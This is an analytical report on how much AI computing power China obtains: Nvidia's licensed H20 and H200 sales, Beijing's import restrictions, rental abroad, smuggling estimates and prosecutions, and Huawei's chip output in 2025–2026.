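- Beijing would accept what Washington is willing to sell: unknown. Xi asked for easier access to chips in September, but his government had held back the H200.
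- The law leaves Trump free to act: unknown until Congress votes on the defence bill and the terms of any waiver are clear.

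## Sales records: how many licensed chips reached China

Sales figures are a better guide than official statements to whether Beijing will accept the chips Washington is willing to sell. Since 2025 Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell two AI chips, the H20 and the H200, in China under licence. Nvidia sold almost no H20s after it received the licences. It sold more H200s, but probably only a small part of the number Washington had cleared, mainly because Beijing held back approval to import them.

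The sales figures come from Nvidia's accounts and earnings calls, and investors could sue the company over a false statement in either. The figures for chips delivered or waiting in warehouses are less reliable because they come from unnamed people quoted in the press. Nvidia's financial quarters end in late January, April, July and October.

| Quarter ending | Chip | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
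| 27 April 2025 | H20 | about $4.6 billion, before the licence requirement of 9 April |
| 27 July 2025 | H20 | none |
| 26 October 2025 | H20 | about $50 million |
| 25 January and 26 April 2026 | H200 | none |
| 26 July 2026 | H200 | less than $890 million |
| 25 October 2026 | Licensed Hopper chips, chiefly the H200 | $2.4 billion |

### The H20 trade did not recover

Nvidia earned about $4.6 billion from H20 sales in the April 2025 quarter, in the ten weeks or so before the licence requirement. This estimate adds two figures that Nvidia reported later. Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) reported that H20 revenue fell by $4 billion between the April and July quarters. In its results for the July quarter, Nvidia (2025) reported about $650 million of H20 sales, none of them to customers based in China.

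Nvidia said at the time that the requirement had stopped another $2.5 billion of deliveries in the same quarter. Some of this demand was probably stockpiling by companies that expected a ban. Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s and parts it no longer expected to sell.

BIS began issuing H20 licences in August 2025. Nvidia left the chip out of its forecast but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, according to Fortune (2025). It sold about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift's summary of the November earnings call, which is 1 to 2.5 per cent of its estimate. According to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, blamed "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China" for the missing orders.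 The American government's 15 per cent share of those sales would have been at most $7.5 million.

AMD did better with its comparable chip, the MI308. In February 2026 it told investors that it had sold about $390 million worth to China in the last quarter of 2025 and expected to sell about $100 million worth in the next. Beijing's pressure on buyers was therefore not a complete ban on American AI chips, and it may have affected Nvidia most. But AMD's $390 million was still less than a tenth of what Nvidia had earned from the H20 in early 2025.

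### Half a year without an H200 delivery

Trump announced sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in December 2025, but by May 2026 Nvidia had delivered none to the roughly ten Chinese companies Washington had cleared to buy them. In July an American trade official said very few had shipped to China and Hong Kong combined (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

On 26 August, Nvidia confirmed its first shipments of licensed H200s to China. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) put them at less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. That revenue was $89 billion worldwide, so the H200s brought in less than $890 million. The first shipments must have left between mid-May and late July, at least five months after Trump's announcement.

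The first reported large deliveries to the mainland came slightly later. In August, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s "in recent weeks" (summarised in Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was more than two and a half times the previous quarter's H200 sales, but only about 2 per cent of the $108 billion total revenue Nvidia had forecast.

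It is hard to say what share of the permitted chips this was. The approved buyers' limits of 75,000 chips each add up to about 750,000, but those limits were probably ceilings, and BIS may have licensed far fewer. In its filing for the July quarter, Nvidia (2026) described its licences as covering "small amounts of H200 products" and said it had shipped only a fraction of them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was asking about $27,000 a chip. At that price, 75,000 chips would cost a single buyer about $2 billion, which is not a small amount even for Nvidia. If BIS did license far fewer chips, a larger share of the permitted chips reached China than the 750,000 total suggests.

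### What Beijing told its companies

Beijing's restrictions began before the H200 was on offer. Its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China and could sell there without a US licence.

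In January 2026, the week BIS changed its policy, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told import agents the H200 was not allowed into the country. Officials also told companies to buy it only if they had to. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch but had not yet settled the conditions. Nvidia had still delivered no H200s to China by May, so neither a US licence nor a reported Chinese approval was a reliable sign that chips would be delivered.

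The restrictions later became rationing. According to Tom's Hardware, every purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Chinese customs was still blocking licensed H200s in mid-September, according to Stan.

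The Chinese ministries did not answer Reuters' questions, so outsiders have to infer most of the reasons. Reuters points to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology, and the reported rule on training fits that explanation well. Chinese chips can take over inference more easily than training, so reserving inference for them gives Huawei and its competitors a large market without holding back the companies that train new models.

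Beijing also has good reason to doubt that the supply of H200s will last, since Washington cut off the H20 in April 2025 and could cut off the H200 too. A company that had built its data centres around the chip would then need a replacement quickly. The licence conditions may be another obstacle, since they require buyers to disclose information to the American government.

Some of the delay could be bargaining, with Beijing refusing the H200 to show that it will only discuss a better offer. That would partly explain why Xi asked for easier access to advanced chips in September while his own customs service was stopping H200s. But he may equally have wanted faster chips, fewer conditions or the option to buy later.

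The effect of further relaxation on sales depends on which motive matters most. If Beijing is protecting Huawei's market, it would probably ration Blackwell chips too, letting in enough for training but not for inference. If it mainly fears another cut-off, access to a faster chip would increase sales less than a promise of continued supply that Washington could not easily break. If the conditions are the problem, BIS could increase sales by easing them, without raising any performance limit.

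### The stock in Hong Kong

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November 2026, awaiting shipment to the mainland. In August, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000, built largely for Chinese customers. These may be mostly the same chips, but Tom's Hardware's summary of the August report does not give their location.

Hong Kong has its own customs service, so chips can arrive there without passing mainland customs. The United States has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export controls since 2020, so H200s sent there still need an American licence. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their allowance off the mainland, and regulators directed them to Hong Kong. In theory, companies could run the chips there and use them remotely from Beijing or Shenzhen.

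Hong Kong would struggle to power 600,000 H200s. Each draws up to 700 watts, so together they would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. That would add roughly 8 per cent to the city's average electricity use of about 5,000 megawatts. The chips would also need data centres with grid connections, in one of the most crowded cities in the world. Most of them are therefore probably in storage, where they provide no computing power.

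If Beijing let in chips that already exist, China could gain a large amount of compute without a new American rule. How quickly this could happen depends partly on whether Nvidia or its Chinese customers own the chips.

### Do the figures fit together?

Dividing $2.4 billion by the price of an H200 gives a rough number of chips sold in the quarter to 25 October, but the price is uncertain. Reuters reported Nvidia's own price as $27,000 in December 2025, but that figure is nearly a year old. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a Chinese university bought two H200 cards in October 2026 for 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $66,000 at about 6.6 yuan to the dollar.

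| Price per chip | Where the price comes from | Chips for $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $27,000 | Nvidia's reported price, December 2025 | about 89,000 |
| $40,000 | an intermediate assumption | 60,000 |
| $66,000 | a university's purchase on the mainland, October 2026 | about 36,000 |

The lowest price is probably nearest to what Nvidia received. The university's price includes the sellers' margins and possibly a scarcity premium. Nvidia also said in August that it had been unable to pass any of the 25 per cent tariff on to its customers. It could easily have done so if they were willing to pay it $66,000 for a $27,000 chip.

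Reuters reported that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If "several" means three to five, they received 30,000 to 50,000 chips in total. That is well below the roughly 89,000 that $2.4 billion would buy at $27,000 each, but it is consistent with a price of $48,000 to $80,000. The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is much further off. At $27,000 each, that many chips would cost about $16 billion, and $2.4 billion would cover them only if each cost $4,000.

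The simplest explanation for the larger gap is that Nvidia had not sold most of the Hong Kong stock. A company books revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, so chips that Nvidia owned in a Hong Kong warehouse would not appear in its sales. The August report that Nvidia was holding chips supports this explanation.

The write-down in Nvidia's accounts also fits that explanation. In the six months to July 2026, the first half of its 2027 financial year, the company took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments. If Nvidia held 500,000 H200s, the charge was $800 per chip, far less than an H200 costs to make, so the company must have expected to sell most of them. By comparison, it had written off $4.5 billion on the H20. Unlike the H20, the H200 also appeals to customers outside China.

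The tariff makes the figure of 600,000 chips harder to explain, because it is due before a licensed H200 can leave the United States for Hong Kong. If importers declared the chips at $27,000 each, the duty on 600,000 would be about $4 billion, more than Nvidia's entire revenue from licensed sales that quarter. It would be odd for Nvidia to pay that much to store chips it might never sell. Perhaps it declared a much lower value, or sent the chips to Hong Kong by a route that avoided the tariff. Or the figure, for which Reuters had only two sources, may be too high, or may include chips that companies had ordered but Nvidia had not yet moved.

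The smaller gap, between 89,000 chips sold and 30,000 to 50,000 obtained, is easier to explain. Some buyers may have taken ownership in Hong Kong and still be waiting for import approval, which would also explain Nvidia's high sales in a quarter when customs was blocking shipments. Smaller approved buyers may have received chips that Reuters' sources did not know about. Kress's figure covered all licensed Hopper products, so it may include some H20s. The "about 10,000" figure is also a round number from one person.

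Adding the July quarter gives an upper estimate of all licensed sales. At $27,000 a chip, Nvidia sold fewer than 33,000 H200s in the July quarter and about 89,000 in the next, or roughly 120,000 in total. That is 16 per cent of the maximum of 750,000 that the ten buyers could have bought. The large internet companies obtained 30,000 to 50,000 chips, or 4 to 7 per cent of that maximum.

Nvidia sold China $4.6 billion of H20s in the ten weeks of early 2025 before the chip was restricted. Analysts commonly put the H20's price at $12,000 to $15,000, which implies some 310,000 to 380,000 chips. By TPP, they equal about 46,000 to 57,000 H200s, roughly as many as the large internet companies are known to have obtained in 2026. The H20s also had at least five times the total memory bandwidth of 50,000 H200s, which makes them more useful for answering users' requests.

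### The halt in November 2026

On 17 November Kress, who was standing in as chief executive after Huang resigned, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. According to AsiaOne, she said Nvidia had no current plans to ship more, but she did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing's restrictions cannot be the whole explanation, because Nvidia had just sold $2.4 billion of chips under them. Political pressure in Washington more likely explains the timing. Huang had resigned five days earlier, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) notes that the scandal had brought closer scrutiny of Nvidia's sales to China. On the day of the call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risks, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200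 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports.

The remote-access rule had come out the day before. It did not change the terms for buying an H200, but it angered Beijing, and Nvidia may have concluded that further import approvals were unlikely. However, Kress did not say when shipments had stopped, so the decision could be older than both the rule and the resignation.

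Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop. If it pays a 25 per cent tariff on the full price of a chip and cannot pass it on, it keeps at most 75 per cent of the price before production costs. Its average gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, was already 75 per cent. Every H200 it sold to China on those terms therefore lowered the average, as Kress confirmed in August. At the time, Nvidia expected demand to exceed supply until at least early 2028. It could probably sell finished H200s elsewhere and had little reason to use scarce memory to make more for China.

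Nvidia's forecast of no further revenue from China is weaker evidence than the halt itself. Its August forecast also assumed no revenue from AI chips in China, but it sold $2.4 billion worth there that quarter (Nvidia, 2026). The company leaves China out because it cannot predict what either government will do, so a forecast of zero does not mean it expects to sell nothing.

Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, but Nvidia had announced no resumption by early December. Licensed chips can now reach China only if Washington, Beijing and Nvidia all agree, and a new concession from Trump would secure only Washington's agreement. Nvidia's would probably be the easiest to regain, since Huang has campaigned for these sales for years. In April, according to Technopolis News, he said that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

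### What the sales figures leave out

None of the figures for "China" in Nvidia's accounts shows how many AI chips arrived there. Revenue from customers with a billing address in China was $2.8 billion in the quarter to July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia later counted the same quarter by where its direct customers have their headquarters, and the figure for China and Hong Kong was almost $4 billion. Neither method tracks where products are shipped. For example, customers billed in Singapore brought in $10.1 billion that quarter, but Nvidia said that products booked there were "almost always shipped elsewhere".

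Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong reached $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed H200s accounted for less than $0.9 billion of that. The remaining $7 billion or more includes gaming and workstation cards, as well as chips that Chinese manufacturers build into computers for customers in other countries. Nvidia does not publish a breakdown.

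Some of these less restricted products can also run AI models. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 but comply with the export rules. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, or about $11,700 each. If the cards need no licence, each must have a TPP below 4,800, so 3 million of them could do at most as much arithmetic as about 900,000 H200s. They would probably be less useful for AI than that many H200s, because cards of this type usually have slower memory and slower links between cards. They also may not all be delivered, and Beijing blocked a similar card in 2025. Even so, the orders could give China more computing power than all the H200s Nvidia has sold there.

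Nvidia's accounts also don't show which chips reach China indirectly. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had arrived through intermediaries. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are recorded as sales to the data centre's owner.

Low sales are also poor evidence of low demand. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A sharp worldwide rise in memory prices explains part of the increase, but such high prices would be unlikely if buyers could order freely from Nvidia.

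The same companies might therefore buy far more if Beijing changed its policy. In a single quarter in early 2025, before Beijing began to discourage purchases of the H20, Nvidia had sold or was ready to deliver about $7 billion worth of the chip to China. Since August 2025, Nvidia has sold China about half that much in licensed chips in total, although the H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20.

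## Investigations and production estimates: compute China gets without licensed purchases

Chinese companies get most of their computing power without buying licensed American chips. If the central estimates for rented, smuggled and Chinese-made chips are right, these sources gave them about 2.6 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. Nvidia sold China roughly 120,000 licensed H200s at most in 2026.

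Relaxing the controls would add to this baseline, which is uncertain. Cloud companies keep their rental contracts confidential and smugglers hide their sales, so estimates of rented and smuggled chips rest largely on press reports and assumptions. Analysts know more about Chinese-made chips.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies rent chips in other countries largely because BIS restricts which chips their foreign subsidiaries can buy. BIS repeated that restriction in guidance on 31 May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese companies had acquired restricted chips through their operations in countries like Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, stressed, also in May, that renting was neither secret nor illegal.

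Most of the known sites are in Southeast Asia. ByteDance, which founded TikTok, has arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, an early Blackwell model, in Malaysia. It is working with Aolani Cloud, and the hardware will cost more than $2.5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Financial Times found that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their Qwen and Doubao models in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*.

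A B200 has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so the two deals with known chip counts add up to about 128,000 H100-equivalents. Other projects are probably larger, especially a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance shares with the American cloud company Oracle, but outsiders can only guess at their size.

Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators were still expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in the summer of 2026, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026). McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* attributes about 30 per cent of demand from very large data-centre customers in East and Southeast Asia, outside mainland China, to Chinese companies. That share includes ordinary cloud services as well as AI. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so a large part of the rental market was already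 under contract when Washington decided to restrict it.

The best-known estimate of the total comes from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria gave each reported project a range of possible sizes, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which many times over picked a random value from each range and added them up. He also multiplied the total to allow for unreported rentals. That multiplier is a judgement, and it is hard to check against the documented deals because the two with known chip counts cover only an eighth of his central estimate.

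*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the sum of rentals that journalists have reported. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not run cloud services, which left 16 million, and then the capacity that American AI developers use, which left 11 million. Further deductions left about 9 million available for anyone to rent. The upper figure would be correct only if Chinese companies rented all of it, so it is a ceiling and not a plausible estimate. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000.

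The reports about Qwen and Doubao suggest that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs. Zakaria doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but during training, chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building, so it matters little that the engineers are in Beijing. Chinese rules on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

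### What the remote-access rule could remove

The November 2026 rule requires a licence once a data centre rents more than about 758 H100s' worth of computing power to Chinese companies. Tencent's deal in Japan is about 50 times that size, and ByteDance's deal with Aolani is about 120 times. Chinese companies could lose most of the computing power they rent if BIS refused every licence and the operators complied, but they would lose little if BIS approved most applications.

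The Institute for Progress estimated in October, before the rule, that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Zakaria's figures put the share at about 36 per cent in early 2026. Rental was therefore growing about as fast as the other routes, and the rule threatens its future growth as well as current use.

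Chinese companies expect to lose some access. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that Tencent would probably have to adjust its schedule for training new models. He said this applied no matter when a company had started leasing. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad, but it was still working out how. Moonshot, a smaller developer, expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses all overseas access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). These companies have a reason to exaggerate the harm, since they want an exemption, but Tencent and Alibaba had to be careful about what they told shareholders.

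It will be hard to tell whether the new rule works without a starting figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent. BIS did not estimate one, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. Those disclosures could give BIS its first reliable figures, but they would come from operators that stand to lose a large customer by reporting accurately.

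### Estimates of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) published the first detailed estimate of smuggling. Its central figure was 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90 per cent range from about 20,000 to 800,000. Part of the evidence came from a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock sellers described implied about 100,000 H100s on offer. CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they do not have, and several can advertise the same ones.

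Two estimates from April 2026 extend the count to the end of 2025. The table gives them in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

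Most of the difference comes from 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of older chips. ChinaTalk also treats each of the 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate as an H100, although about a third were probably the slower A100. Epoch AI converts the same chips to 103,000 H100-equivalents.

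Epoch AI estimates the total from both the supplier's and the buyer's end of the trade. Its diversion estimate starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted from legitimate suppliers, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adds an allowance for undetected smuggling, which is the largest source of uncertainty. If every allegation were true and investigators had found 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents. If they had found 10 per cent, it would be 2.8 million. Epoch AI uses 25 per cent as its central value, partly because researchers have found similar detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also discounts the allegations, since some may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, and arrives at about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

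Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, which allows totals from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. The simulation makes such extremes unlikely, but its range still runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a central value of 700,000.

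The two estimates have fairly close central values, but this is only mildly reassuring. Their ranges are so wide that they would overlap almost regardless of the true figure, and the estimates rely on some of the same cases.

Neither organisation has published an estimate for 2026. Smuggling seems to respond to what China can buy legally. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips in about three months, according to the Financial Times. Grey-market demand appeared to fall when Washington said it would allow the H20 again, though Epoch AI does not know whether demand recovered once Beijing discouraged purchases. The arrests of 2026 may also have reduced smuggling.

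### What prosecutors have shown

The largest criminal case concerns Supermicro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, in connection with an alleged $2.5 billion scheme (Fortune, 2026). The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, all in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also wrote that "most" of the servers went there, so Epoch AI assumes that China received between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth. No court has yet tested these claims.

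Once the case became public, it raised Zakaria's simulation estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. Another case of that size could easily change the estimate again.

Other prosecutions involve far fewer chips. In Florida, prosecutors told a court that a group had shipped 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Officials stopped two further shipments, including one of 50 H200s that the government now wants to confiscate. A plea agreement in another case, involving a company called Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s that the parties believe reached China. A plea agreement is much stronger evidence than a newspaper report or an untested charge, but the number of chips admitted is tiny compared with the estimated total.

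### The Megaspeed case

Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged diversion on Epoch AI's list. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, by November 2025, but that Nvidia's inspectors had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000, mostly Blackwells, would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s.

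Megaspeed denies sending chips to China illegally. It still stands by a December 2025 statement that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and found "no evidence of any violations", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026).

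The American government has not cleared Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026 the two departments promised to prosecute any crime that "may have occurred". Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. Megaspeed has pledged to cooperate with the American authorities, according to Scripps News' *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation* (2026).

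Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to a Bloomberg finding reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had reportedly also bought from a server maker, so Nvidia's ban may not have covered all its supplies. These late imports could explain part of the gap between Bloomberg's two numbers if they arrived after the inspections. At $40,000 a chip, though, $787 million would pay for fewer than 20,000. The remaining 30,000 could be in storage, at a site that Nvidia did not visit, or in China. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

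Officials can also relax controls by enforcing them slowly, and the wish for good relations between the leaders may have slowed enforcement against Megaspeed. In November 2026 Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to the company. Trump then suggested, according to ABC News, that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, a suspected diverter got more time to import chips without any change to the rules. Trump's remark is weak evidence, since he was speaking during a dispute between two cabinet members.

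### Chips made in China

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects the same 2026 figure. Those 1.5 million chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship worldwide.

The combined speed of the chips Huawei makes each year is growing more slowly than their number. If three quarters of the 2025 chips were the 910C and the rest the older 910B, they equalled roughly 530,000 H100s. On that assumption, output in H100-equivalents rises by about two thirds in 2026, while the number of chips nearly doubles. The new Ascend 950 is equivalent to only half an H100, compared with about three quarters for the 910C. The 950 contains much less silicon, apparently because Huawei now depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry,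 instead of on dies from TSMC.

A smaller die is easier to make because a single defect can ruin it. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is roughly:

good share = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls with die size using a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those dies work, the same defect rate would leave only 12 per cent working at 800 square millimetres. By the same formula, about 18 per cent would work at 665 square millimetres, the size of each of the two dies in a 910C, and about 35 per cent at 400 square millimetres, the size of each die in a 950. SMIC's real yields are secret and the 70 per cent is an assumption, but the pattern explains why Huawei accepted a slower chip.

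Memory limits output even more. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US controls took effect. A 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of where the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips comes from. The last column converts the chip counts using the ratios above.

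| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Foreign HBM therefore supports over 40 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output, measured by speed, while Chinese HBM supports only about 14 per cent. The smuggled amounts are the least certain numbers in the table. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in distributors' revenue and calls the result "highly speculative".

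Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, and a system that connects 15,488 of them are not due until the last quarter of 2027, so they will add little that year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. A rough interpolation gives about 350,000 for 2027. Another 750,000 chips with slower memory would bring the total to about 730,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than in 2026. Huawei's output could therefore fall in 2027 unless it smuggles more HBM or makes more chips without it.

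Chinese factories also lack tools. American, Dutch and Japanese controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects the gap to last until at least 2030. Huawei hopes to make up for it by stacking layers of circuits. China can still import most of the tools for that, but the first stacked Ascend chip is not due until 2030.

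Other Chinese companies make many AI chips, though most are much slower. ChinaTalk counts about 470,000 from Alibaba, 200,000 from Baidu, 170,000 from Cambricon and 160,000 from Hygon up to early 2026. These four companies and five smaller makers add about 200,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei's 700,000. Alibaba is catching up, and in September its chief executive called its new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, according to ABC News. If these companies keep a fifth of the market, China will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. They compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM, so some of their growth could reduce Huawei's production.

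In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. The gap is probably due to Huawei's stocks of foreign parts, which an estimate based on what SMIC and CXMT could make in 2025 would leave out. Kessler's figure is therefore too low to be a good guide to 2025 production, but it does show that output could fall once those stocks run out.

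### The total and how far to trust it

ChinaTalk's estimate for all routes is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including about 460,000 that China bought legally, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Nick Corvino's companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts instead from how much computing Chinese AI services and training runs need, and also arrives at 2.8 million. The match gives only limited support to the estimate, because Corvino calculated a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and then assumed that companies use only 20 per cent of their total capacity at any time. At 30 per cent the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10 per cent 5.6 million.

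The estimate can also be checked against a Chinese government speech that a ChinaTalk reader cited in response. The speech put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit operations, which is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China, but half as many H100s if the official meant 8-bit operations.

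The final table uses Epoch AI's estimate for diverted chips, because it draws on more cases than ChinaTalk's, and uses ChinaTalk's estimates for the other routes. The three ranges should not be added together, because the routes are unlikely to all be at the low end or all at the high end. The figures compare peak speeds. Huawei's chips and smuggled chips without Nvidia's support are less likely to approach their peak speeds than rented chips, so rented chips probably provide a larger share of China's usable computing power than the figures suggest.

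| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Date and method | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental abroad | 1.03 million (ChinaTalk) | 0.6–1.8 million | April 2026; simulation based on reported projects | 0.67 million from reported rentals; ceiling of 9 million (King) |
| Diverted chips | 0.66 million (Epoch AI) | 0.29–1.6 million | Total through 2025; simulation based on alleged cases and dealers' sales | 0.45 million (ChinaTalk) |
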